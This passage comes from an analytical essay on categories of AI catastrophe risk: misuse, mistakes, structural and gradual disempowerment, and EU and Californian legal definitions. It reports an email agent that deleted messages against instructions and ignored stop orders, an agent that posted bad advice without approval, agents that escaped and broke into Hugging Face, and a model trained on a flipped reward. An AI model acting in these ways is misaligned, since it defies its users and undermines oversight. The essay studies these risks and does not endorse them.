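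Rob Bensinger, another participant, thought the underlying distinction, whatever the terminology, was simply whether the developers intended the bad outcome. If someone tried to become a dictator with an AI he had failed to align, Bensinger would count the result as an accident, because the would-be dictator's wishes make no difference once the AI is pursuing something else.

Krueger asked whether "intend" meant that the developers sought the outcome or only that they could predict it. He would not call a known side effect an accident. If intending means only seeking, a company that foresees a disaster and carries on belongs in the same group as one that had no warning. The first might respond to fines or regulation, while the second needs better information. Between May and July, OpenAI moved from something near the second position towards the first, although it did not want the agents to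 escape in either month.

Byrnes himself gave an example that is neither misuse nor an accident. Two countries each use AI to try to win a war, both AIs do roughly what their generals want, and between them they kill everyone. He would not call this misuse, because neither side need be a villain, or an accident, because neither AI disobeyed. Krueger replied that the designers still hardly intended extinction, since people's intentions leave a great deal unspecified. By then the two agreed on the main point, that "accident or misuse" is a poor way to divide the risk of extinction, though Byrnes still thought it fairly clear in most cases whether an AI was doing what its designers wanted.

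Another reader proposed "recklessness" or "gross negligence" to replace "accident". Bensinger doubted that this would help, because a researcher who hears about the risk of recklessness will find nothing in her own workday that feels reckless and conclude that the warning is meant for somebody else. He also feared that people would argue about developers' psychology instead of examining the AI. The staff who let the test run on 27 June had an alarm, a cause for it and an apparently harmless explanation, and they may well have felt they were doing their jobs.

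## Harm from stupidity

Nobody at OpenAI wanted the July break-in, but the agents behind it were skilled and knowingly broke the rules. Much harm requires far less skill, such as when an engineer types a minus sign instead of a plus, a manager believes a confidently worded report that is wrong, or a program deletes files its owner wanted sorted.

The stupidity objection is that both routes to catastrophe overlook this kind of harm because each assumes a capable villain. Misuse requires a person who can turn an AI system into a weapon, and loss of control, as people usually picture it, requires a machine that can outwit its makers. Planners who think this way will look out for terrorists, would-be dictators and scheming AIs, but they may miss a mediocre system in an important job whose owner trusts it too much and whose regulator no longer scrutinizes it. Such a system could do enormous damage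 even if everyone involved meant well.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, count only intentional harm as misuse and explicitly exclude accidents and incompetent use. The exclusion suits their subject, which is when to restrict what AI systems can do and who can use them. For example, they discuss having developers check users against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists, which would not catch a well-meaning customer who misunderstands the product.

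Harm from stupidity can arise when a machine makes an error, when a user trusts the machine too much, or when institutions fail to notice the problem or respond to it. Real cases often combine these, but each requires different precautions.

### The agent that deleted an inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used OpenClaw to help with her email. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on its owner's computer. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it takes the initiative instead of waiting for commands, and it is most useful with complete access to its owner's digital life.

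Yue told the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. It began deleting messages in bulk. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it carried on, so she ran to the computer and shut down everything the agent was running.

Yue had used the same routine for weeks on a "toy inbox" without trouble, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her real inbox was far bigger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent compresses the earlier part, a process called compaction. Yue believes her instruction to wait disappeared during compaction. Beforehand, she had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. She called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said the weeks of success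 had made her overconfident.

Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. The harm was minor either way, but the case is worrying because the user was an expert on AI systems that don't do what people want, had given the agent a clear instruction, and had first tested it on something unimportant.

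Nobody intended the harm. The agent acted against its user's wishes, although it is hard to say whether it knew. Yue could stop it only by reaching the computer. The simplest way to prevent the deletions would have been to give the agent read-only access to her email, which is enough for an agent that only makes suggestions. Her instruction was one sentence in the agent's working memory, where compaction could remove it, but a permission set in the email account would have stayed in force.

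Many owners take fewer precautions than Yue did. James Wilson, a technology editor, told Krebs on Security that far too many people install OpenClaw on a personal device without isolating it from the rest of the device.

### Trusting a mediocre machine

Yue saw at once that something was wrong, but an error that looks like a good answer can do more damage because people act on it. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026) mentions another incident at Meta, in which an internal AI agent posted an answer without approval. The agent only gave advice, but the advice was inaccurate, and an employee who trusted and followed it exposed sensitive data for a while to staff who had no right to see it.

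A speculative story posted on an online forum imagines a whole society that trusts AI in this way. A technology company buys an architecture firm and replaces almost all the architects with a chatbot. A property developer who loves art deco designs an apartment block by talking to it. The pictures look wonderful, but the design leaves out the boiler room and puts the basement in the wrong place for the pipes. The windows let in so much heat that residents spend heavily on air conditioning, and the walls grow mould. The chatbot agreed to all of the developer's ideas, including some that a human architect would have told him were bad.

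The developer still makes more money than he would have with an architect, because investors are subsidising the chatbot. The residents suffer the consequences of his mistake, and a housing shortage stops them from moving out.

The same thing then happens in medicine, teaching and government. People who have never done these jobs think they are easy to automate. As experts lose their jobs, fewer people can recognise a bad answer, and the AI systems have less expert work to learn from. Planes crash and the power supply becomes unreliable, but the company blames saboteurs. An enthusiast at the company then takes charge of military reform and has the nuclear warning system rebuilt around AI. The new system does well in more than a million hours of simulations. The company's chief executive asks a chatbot ten times whether it is safe to connect the system to the launch controls, and the answer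 is always yes. A few months later the system mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

Nobody in the story wants a war, and no AI disobeys an order. If a person had made the launch decision, they would have had a chance to notice the balloons. People could have stopped the decline at many points, but those who profited from it had no reason to, and those who suffered from it didn't have the power.

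The story's author considers the scenario very unlikely, partly because the public would probably rebel long before the end, but still finds it more plausible than the usual tales of superintelligence. The AI only has to be good enough to fool people. Good aims wouldn't prevent the harm, since a friendly machine can still kill people through incompetence and is easier to trust. Better AI wouldn't remove the danger if people's confidence in it grew faster than its abilities.

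The story also assumes that AI makes little progress on difficult work, which is hard to believe after hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face. The point about confidence holds without that assumption. Users who stay alert when a system is wrong one time in ten will stop checking when it is wrong only one time in ten thousand.

AI safety research could suffer from the same misplaced trust. Kendiukhov summarises John Wentworth's argument that "slop" is a more likely path to disaster than a scheming AI. Suppose a developer asks an early advanced system how to control its more powerful successors. The answer may be so hard to check that the developer accepts a wrong one, even though the system never tried to deceive anyone. The developer then builds a successor and loses control of it. A planner who prepares only for scheming would not be looking for such an error.

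### When the response is inept

Kendiukhov's own concern is institutions. In most AI takeover stories, including *AI 2027*, the AI is brilliant because reasonably competent people would catch anything less. These stories can persuade sceptics who think people would resist, but Kendiukhov wants more scenarios in which people barely resist.

In one example, AI systems slightly better than human scientists work with human sympathisers to create a supervirus. The systems can do original research but can't rapidly improve themselves. The work is slow, and the group describes some of it on public blogs. Some people are alarmed but have no authority to stop it, and the people in charge are busy or think the danger is exaggerated. In other examples, a ministry tells a developer to switch off its safety filters because they hurt industry, and companies leave out a safety technique because it would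 raise their costs by 2 per cent.

To show that such blunders are realistic, Kendiukhov lists real examples, including a bug at OpenAI described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). OpenAI was training a model to write text that people rated highly. Somebody accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while reorganising the code, so the model learned to seek low ratings. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that kept the model close to natural language. With both signs flipped, the model still wrote fluently while seeking the lowest ratings. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

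The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. The raters were judging new output while the model trained, so they were in a good position to notice, but they had no way to stop the run. The researchers suggested letting any rater halt training, just as Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord to stop the line.

Nobody was harmed, and a company today would probably notice such a crude fault sooner. But training still depends on a reward that engineers can get wrong. Many developers now use a reward model, a second AI system that scores the first one's answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that 1,000 examples of harmful preferences from one subject area were enough to reverse a leading reward model's preferences in seven other areas. The reversal was deliberate, but a careless developer who let a bad batch of data into training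 might cause a similar one by accident.

In Kendiukhov's supervirus scenario, the AIs have bad aims and the sympathisers knowingly help them, so it isn't a separate route to catastrophe from misuse and loss of control. It suggests that both require less skill than people assume and so could happen sooner. It also strengthens the case for mundane improvements, such as deciding in advance who has to respond to an alarm.

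One reader replied that AIs of this kind would probably fail to kill everyone, because AI development depends on chip factories and research laboratories, which a large disaster would disrupt long before everyone died. The reader imagined an internet so full of scams and faulty code that people went back to paper and AI development stalled. Another reader hoped that a damaging near miss would make organisations more careful. OpenAI's record in 2026 somewhat supports this hope, since its monitors caught a misbehaving model much faster in September than in July.

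Human stupidity could also protect people. Adam Elkus argued in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis, that a machine mastermind would run into the same obstacles as a human one. When Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine, his informants, spies and officers all told their superiors what they wanted to hear, so he badly misjudged how Ukrainians would respond. An AI that relied on people would have the same problem, because they would misunderstand it, cheat it and feed it false data. Elkus objected that in the usual stories, human folly only helps the machine, though he did not claim that such folly rules out an AI catastrophe.

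His argument works best against plots that need many human helpers. It is less reassuring about Nathan Reeves, who replaces his helpers with machines, and it doesn't apply to errors. A warning system can mistake balloons for missiles without manipulating anyone, and false data would make such mistakes more frequent.

### Google DeepMind's reply

The safety plan by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind makes room for harm without a villain. It divides the risks into four areas according to what drives them:

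| Area | What drives the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user is an adversary | A hacker uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI is an adversary | A system gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
| Mistakes | The world is complicated | A system that runs a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance |
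| Structural risks | Incentives and culture | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities |

The plan then concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because a developer acting alone can do little about them. They leave out mistakes because they are concerned with harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, and they think mistakes are much less likely to cause it than misuse or misalignment.

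They point out that engineers already test and design systems so that human errors very rarely end in disaster, and they expect the same methods to work on errors by AI. They add that where an attack is plausible, defences built to withstand a determined attacker should also withstand a blunder. To reduce the risk further, they would make systems more capable and keep them away from decisions with extreme stakes. They would also introduce systems in stages, as companies have done with self-driving cars, and use "shields", which check that an action is safe before the system carries it out. One AI system that cooled data centres used such a shield.

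Shah and colleagues allow two exceptions. The first is that an AI system doing scientific research might invent something terrible without realising it. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Scientists have already warned about mirror life, but there may be no warning about the next such discovery. The second exception is military, because competition could push armies to use AI despite the danger. The nuclear war in the forum story falls under this exception, so it doesn't refute their argument.

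The point about attackers is weaker than it looks. Defences against attackers mostly keep outsiders out, whereas an AI system that makes a mistake often already has valid permissions. A password stops a stranger from deleting someone's email, but it didn't stop OpenClaw, because Yue had given the agent access.

Shah and colleagues expect safety engineering to contain mistakes only "as long as we continue to apply" it to AI systems. Kendiukhov could agree that these methods work and still doubt that people will keep using them. In June, for example, OpenAI received an alarm, had an explanation for it, and let its test continue. The two sides disagree mainly about how organisations behave under pressure.

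### Ten errors a day, or a million at once

Testing also works much better on some errors than on others. Suppose copies of one AI model together make a million decisions a day, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong. On average, they make ten errors a day.

If the copies fail independently, the errors are scattered. A day might have seven errors or thirteen, but one with thirty or more would come about once in 11,000 years. A hospital or a bank can plan for this by checking a sample of decisions, correcting the errors it finds and insuring itself against the rest. A trial of a million decisions would reveal about ten errors, enough for a rough estimate of the rate.

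Now suppose that the copies always fail together, because they share a flaw that appears only in certain conditions. The average is still ten errors a day, but on 99,999 days out of 100,000 nothing goes wrong, and on the remaining day all million decisions are wrong. A company that watched the system for a year would have a 99.6 per cent chance of seeing no errors, and might well conclude that the system was perfect.

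One such day in 100,000 is about one every 274 years. If the world relied on 274 such systems, each with its own hidden flaw, there would be about one such day every year.

Real systems fall between these extremes, and a good tester actively tries to make the system fail. Yue's toy inbox never got large enough to trigger compaction, so weeks of success gave her no evidence about what would happen when compaction occurred. An afternoon with a very large fake inbox might have exposed the flaw. Ordinary testing can therefore find shared errors if somebody thinks of the right conditions. The million simulated hours in the forum story were useless because none of the simulations contained anything like the balloons.

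Some research bears on which kind of error AI systems make. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. If the right answer to a question is A and the model says B every time, its error is all bias. If its answer varies among B, C and D, much of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues calculated variance as a share of total error. A share of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and a share of 1 means its failures have no consistent direction.

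The longer the models spent reasoning or taking actions, the larger this share became. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but often less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues, who include Anthropic staff, conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This gives some support to the stupidity objection, but they tested models from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

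The experiments tested one model repeating one task, rather than many deployed copies. But it is reasonable to infer that variance would cause different errors in different copies, while bias would cause the same error in all of them. If so, the results are fairly good news for Shah and colleagues, because varied errors are easier to catch, for example by asking several times and taking the most common answer.

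That remedy doesn't help with bias. The chief executive in the forum story asks his chatbot ten times whether the warning system is safe. If each answer had an independent 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, the chance of all ten being wrong would be 1 in ten billion. But if there is a 1 in 10 chance that the chatbot has misunderstood the question, and it gives the same answer every time, the chance of ten wrong answers is still 1 in 10. Asking a different developer's model would be better, unless both models had learned the same misconception.

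Copies that usually err at random can also fail together if something outside them goes wrong. The investment agent that mistook pounds for pence lost one firm £2 million. If a thousand firms had used the same model and the same supplier of share prices, they would have spent £2 billion on the same shares within minutes of one another.

### Which errors could become catastrophic

Even that would probably not be a catastrophe, because a stock exchange can suspend trading and cancel some of the orders. To cause mass death, a mistake would have to do irreparable damage before people could intervene. It would also have to affect a great many people, through either one enormous action or many copies of a system making the same error.

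The deletion of Yue's email was fast and perhaps irreversible, but it affected one inbox. A fault shared by every system that manages a power grid could black out a continent. Most of the damage could be reversed if engineers restored power within hours, but much less could be if the fault had burned out equipment that takes months to replace.

Suppose 10,000 hospitals use the same AI system to write prescriptions, and an update makes it misplace decimal points. If each hospital gives ten fatal doses before anyone understands the problem, 100,000 people die. A rule that kept AI away from decisions with extreme stakes would not have applied, because no individual prescription would look like one.

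Shah and colleagues observe that in few settings could a small number of actions, with no adversary behind them, plausibly cause severe harm. That is probably true, but the hospital case involves many actions. Heavy reliance on one model in essential services should therefore be listed with their two exceptions. Their remedies would still help if people applied them to the whole group of hospitals. The supplier could update a hundred hospitals first and wait a week before updating the rest. A separate program, from another company, could reject any dose above a fixed limit. Both precautions are small burdens compared with the harm, although a supplier in a hurry may object to waiting a week, and hospitals may grow tired of a program that sometimes rejects correct prescriptions.

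A nuclear warning system is harder to protect, because one error could cause a catastrophe and there may be only minutes to correct it. Shah and colleagues note that American and Chinese leaders have affirmed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. This rules out connecting an AI directly to the launch controls, as in the story, but it would not stop a frightened president from believing a false warning from an AI.

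### What the machine knew

Shah and colleagues distinguish a mistake from misalignment by what the AI system knew. They use "knew" broadly, to cover anything inside the system or its training. This test is hard to apply to OpenClaw.

If compaction had wiped out every trace of Yue's instruction, the agent no longer had the information it needed, and the deletions were a mistake. But Yue also sent it orders to stop. If the agent processed those orders and kept deleting, it had the information, and the deletions were not a mistake. If it was partway through a long series of deletions and would read new messages only at the end, they were still a mistake. Screenshots of the conversation can't show whether the agent had processed the orders before it continued.

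The agent's later apology is poor evidence of whether it had the user's instruction in memory while it was deleting messages. Windows Central reports that the agent admitted breaking her instruction and promised to get explicit approval in future. That might mean the instruction had been available to it all along. But language models tend to agree with a user who accuses them of something, and her complaints could have told the agent what it had done wrong.

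The power grid example has the same difficulty. Suppose the system could have opened the file containing the maintenance record but didn't. It had no information about the faulty line, so overloading it looks like a mistake. But if investigators then discover that training had rewarded the system for working quickly, and that it had learned to skip such files, the same power cut counts as misalignment because the reason for the harm was inside the system.

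OpenAI's flipped reward also counts as misalignment, even though it began with a programming error, a clear case of human stupidity. Shah and colleagues include faulty rewards among the causes of misalignment because the reward shapes the system itself. In this case, the error produced a model that reliably pursued the opposite of what its developers wanted.

Counting errors from faulty training as misalignment weakens the claim that mistakes rarely cause severe harm, because it makes the claim partly true by definition. The remaining mistakes are mostly cases where the system lacked some fact about the world, and those are the easiest to prevent because developers can supply the fact. Reclassifying developers' blunders doesn't make them rarer, but it does put them in the part of the plan that Shah and colleagues work out in detail. There, monitoring might catch a badly trained model whether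 the cause was a subtle flaw in the reward or a misplaced minus sign.

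## Gradual disempowerment: harm without a culprit

Every case of stupidity involves an error, such as a flipped sign or a computer mistaking a balloon for a missile. But people might also lose power through decisions that make sense to whoever makes them. A company replaces its accountants with software that is cheaper and more accurate. A ministry does the same with its clerks. A lonely man spends his evenings with a chatbot because he finds it more patient than his neighbours. After some decades, the economy and the government might no longer depend on people or do much for them, even though no AI system had rebelled and nobody had seized power.

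*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) names this process and argues that it could become irreversible. One of its six authors, David Krueger, had objected to dividing AI risk into accident and misuse. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, attention and consent, so they have to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may matter more than the steering. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

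If AI did almost every job better than people, institutions would no longer depend on human workers. People would also have less power to steer those institutions, since strikes would lose most of their force. None of this requires misaligned AI. David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin on the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that society could head towards outcomes nobody wants even if every AI system faithfully served its owner.

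### Work and money

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of it for over a century. That pay funds much of the spending. Strangers grow, ship and pour your coffee because you have money, which you have mainly because somebody needs your work.

If AI does the work, less money goes to wages and firms have less reason to make what people want. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to a faster rival. Governments also tax and regulate human employment much more heavily than AI, which gives firms another reason to replace people. Employers and students may stop investing in skills they expect AI to acquire, which would speed up the shift to AI.

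Economists usually reply that people can always find some work worth trading, even when machines are better at everything. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks the trouble of employing people would cancel the gain, just as employers don't want twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. Wiblin added that machines might eventually do the work for less than it costs to feed a person.

Wages may give little warning of gradual disempowerment. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before AI can do every task. Ten years of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence against the worry. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that disempowerment could also start while people still have jobs. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working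 alone, and if the teams' output reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from those values.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people are richer than today but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

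### Culture

Beliefs, habits, stories and songs compete to spread. Some spread because they help people and others because they exploit human weaknesses, but until now all have needed human minds to carry them. This has limited the harm, since a belief that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect he describes as opposed to both violence and sex.

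AI systems can now write and recommend material that other AI systems can read, so an idea could spread among them whether or not it did people any good. Kulveit and colleagues see an early case, though one that did little harm, in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies will now take on the role after a few lines of prompting.

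*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of disempowerment, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Tom Davidson, whose report on AI-enabled coups appeared earlier, has suggested nearly the opposite: that AI systems will have to make culture people like as long as people do most of the spending. Duvenaud replied that this market might survive but would be tiny beside a machine economy that could crush it in many ways. His reply concedes quite a lot, since it makes the cultural danger depend heavily on the economic one.

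### A state that no longer lives on wages

Governments have needed their people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Duvenaud repeats an account in which Prussia began educating its population in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed trained citizens, and the elite gave way because states without such armies lost wars. He fears the same competition could have the opposite effect once an educated public adds nothing to a country's strength.

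Suppose a government collects £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. If half the workforce strikes for a month and stops earning and spending, the government loses about £3.3 billion, so it has good reason to settle. Because most of its revenue comes from workers, it also has good reason to fund the schools and hospitals that keep them productive.

Some decades later, AI does most of the work. The government now collects £300 billion, £290 billion from taxes on AI companies and £10 billion from workers. The same strike costs it about £0.4 billion, little more than a thousandth of its revenue. An AI company that pays a tenth of the company taxes can threaten to move abroad, which would cost the government £29 billion. Nobody has changed the constitution, and a finance minister who funds power stations instead of universities is making a defensible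 budget decision.

People still need to live, so the government pays everyone a basic income. This eases the economic problem but worsens the political one, because citizens who once funded the state now depend on it for income, which gives it power over them. Duvenaud expects that people with no other income would campaign full time for a bigger share. Governments would be tempted to restrict their protests, and would no longer need to let people move about freely to keep the economy going.

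Citizens could try to use one institution to protect another, but Kulveit and colleagues think each attempt may leave them more exposed elsewhere. If citizens ask the state to regulate AI-made propaganda, officials gain power over what citizens read. If they demand more direct democracy, policy becomes more vulnerable to whatever is shaping public opinion. AI companies can also use their profits to influence both lawmakers and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

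The evidence for this mechanism comes largely from "rentier states", which live on income from oil or other resources and depend less on their citizens. Duvenaud compares Saudi Arabia, where people with comfortable state jobs have very little political freedom, with Norway, where a strong democracy shared out the oil wealth. Norway shows that a government with such income doesn't have to turn against its people. But neither country is a full test, because both still need human workers and soldiers.

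Taxing AI, the usual remedy, would also give governments income that lets them do without their citizens' money. *Position* (2026) proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend taxing AI revenue, partly to pay for human participation in important sectors. Whether such a tax protects people depends on whether voters keep control over how the government spends the revenue.

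### Looking past the last person to act

No single decision in this story caused the outcome, which is why discussions of accident and misuse tend to miss it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the general point in 2019. Efforts to stop malicious people or make engineers more careful assume that the danger would shrink a good deal if one person behaved differently. With a structural risk, it often wouldn't. It may be more useful to ask what conditions made the harm likely, just as one might ask why a slope was so steep rather than which skier set off the avalanche.

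The main example is nuclear deterrence. A country is deterred from attacking if it expects its victim to strike back, so each side tries to keep some missiles and submarines safe from a first strike. AI could make these weapons much easier to find by getting better at sorting through surveillance data. A government that feared losing them would then be under pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. Any resulting war might involve no AI weapons. The AI would have analysed its data correctly, and perhaps nobody would have misused it, but it would still have made the war more likely.

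In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone warn against treating "structural" as a separate category of risk. It is mainly a way of looking at a risk, and it can explain accidents and misuse too. The Uber crash, for example, had structural causes but also involved some incompetence. The warning is fair, but Clarke and Whittlestone also describe cases that fit neither of the older two categories, in which capable, well-meaning people hand over control to AI because they can't otherwise compete.

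### Slow decline and sudden collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides the risks by how the damage happens. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

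Her thought experiment is set in 2040. Fake material has made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Societies might survive any one of these problems alone, but each makes the others harder to handle.

Gradual disempowerment unfolds at a similar pace to Kasirzadeh's scenario but need not end the same way. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the world grows visibly more fragile and then collapses. The world Kulveit and colleagues describe might have low crime, fast growth and good public services throughout, so anyone watching for a crisis would see nothing wrong. Another difference is that Kasirzadeh's scenario has many culprits, including hackers and propagandists, although none of them causes the collapse alone.

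Duvenaud thinks the most likely future begins with some gradual disempowerment and ends with a faster takeover, by a misaligned AI or by people staging a coup. The gradual disempowerment would make the takeover easier, because a public with few remaining connections to the army and the civil service would have few ways to resist.

### Is it a third route?

Someone who wants to keep only two routes can answer that loss of control has an active and a passive form. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes this distinction from the *International AI Safety Report*. In the active form, AI systems get around or oppose human oversight. In the passive form, people delegate important decisions because they trust the systems or feel pressure to compete, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. Agent-4 would then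 be an active case, and the state funded by AI taxes would be a passive one.

The answer fits the ordinary meaning of "loss of control" but not the definition used so far. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control without an AI gaining it, much as a driver can lose control of a car on ice. But the definition requires AI systems to act in ways that the people responsible for them don't want and can't stop. In the tax example, each system does what its owner wants, and the owner could switch it off. Only the combined result is unwanted, and nobody is responsible for it.

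If we widen the definition of loss of control to include a society losing control of its institutions, the category covers cases with very different remedies. Engineers could fight Agent-4 by reading its reasoning, probing its network and shutting it down. In the tax example, a probe would find no deception, and a company that shut down its AI would lose its business to a competitor. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the scenario as "gradual loss of control" and concludes that much of the work is in managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. An AI laboratory can't do that. If its safety plan has a chapter called "loss of control" that covers only the active form, readers may assume that somebody has dealt with the passive form too.

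The four questions also separate the two. Nobody intended the harm. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post noted that the law calls knowingly causing a side effect "oblique intent", but even this term fits badly when each company contributes so little to the result. No AI knowingly acted against instructions. Enough people acting together could have stopped the process early on, but no company or country could have stopped it alone.

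No single change would have prevented it either. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the problem first, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions or restrict AI systems from owning assets. People could have AI delegates to argue for their interests. Kulveit and colleagues expect the restrictions to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit companies lose by following a rule, the harder they will try to avoid it, and countries that restrict AI may fall behind those that don't. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

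The outcome would count as a catastrophe only if it lasted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose meaningful influence, and they lose every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence alone meets neither condition. Modern cities depend completely on electricity, but their residents can still vote out a mayor. In the tax example, the dangerous moment comes when elections and protests can no longer change government policy, which may be long after most people have stopped working.

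### Objections and replies

If AI systems really serve their users, they could warn people that their position is weakening and advise them on how to vote, organise and bargain to protect it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. He doubts it is enough, because people can see a disaster such as a world war coming and still fail to work together to prevent it. Their efforts to protect themselves may even bring the war closer. He also expects governments to keep the most obedient AI for themselves and leave the public with versions that won't help organise an effective protest.

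The first reply, about the failure to cooperate, supports Duvenaud's thesis better than the second because it needs no culprit. In the second, a government that deliberately withholds good advice to stay in power is a culprit, and the case starts to look like a human takeover. However, good AI might also make cooperation easier by forecasting what will happen without an agreement and by helping to enforce one. Duvenaud accepts this and says it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

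Another objection is that people will own the AI systems, so the profits will make them richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replies that the English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Ordinary people may do worse, since several of the leading AI companies were still private when he spoke and small investors couldn't buy shares in them directly. But the aristocrats' decline was mainly relative, and he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep a small share forever.

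Wiblin objected that the Earth is a tiny part of the resources available in space, so a machine economy could set some of the Earth aside for people while giving up almost nothing. Duvenaud asked who would commit to doing that. A single government might protect a forest for its monkeys, he argued, but if a city grows one house at a time, whoever lives next to the forest will want the next piece of it.

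Wiblin also doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to make an elected government strip its citizens of their rights, especially while they were still wealthy and able to protest. This may be the weakest step in the political argument, and research has not settled it. At a conference Duvenaud helped organise, one speaker explained how competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant responded with a game-theory model in which two rival powers both keep spending heavily on welfare.

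The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while AI still depended on people for important work, those people would keep their bargaining power, and Duvenaud says he wouldn't be very scared of a government run by machines as long as people remained indispensable. How reassuring this is depends on how many people are indispensable. A state that needed ten million nurses and electricians would have to keep most families content, while one that needed only five thousand chip engineers could look after them and neglect everyone else.

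## How laws and official reports divide the risks

A developer that has signed the European Union's code of practice must check whether its new model could help someone make nerve gas, but it has no equally firm duty to check whether the model will help make voters unnecessary to their government. Laws attach duties to particular risks, so companies examine a risk that legislators left out only if they choose to.

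### Two legal texts

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and others, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that deals with catastrophes.

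Every signatory to the Code must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents that a model helps cause; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also search for other "systemic risks" to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents and concentration of power.

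The Code sets no minimum number of deaths. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The EU presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they wrote for only 5 to 15 companies and warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years.

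California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, does set a minimum. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

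- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. It imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

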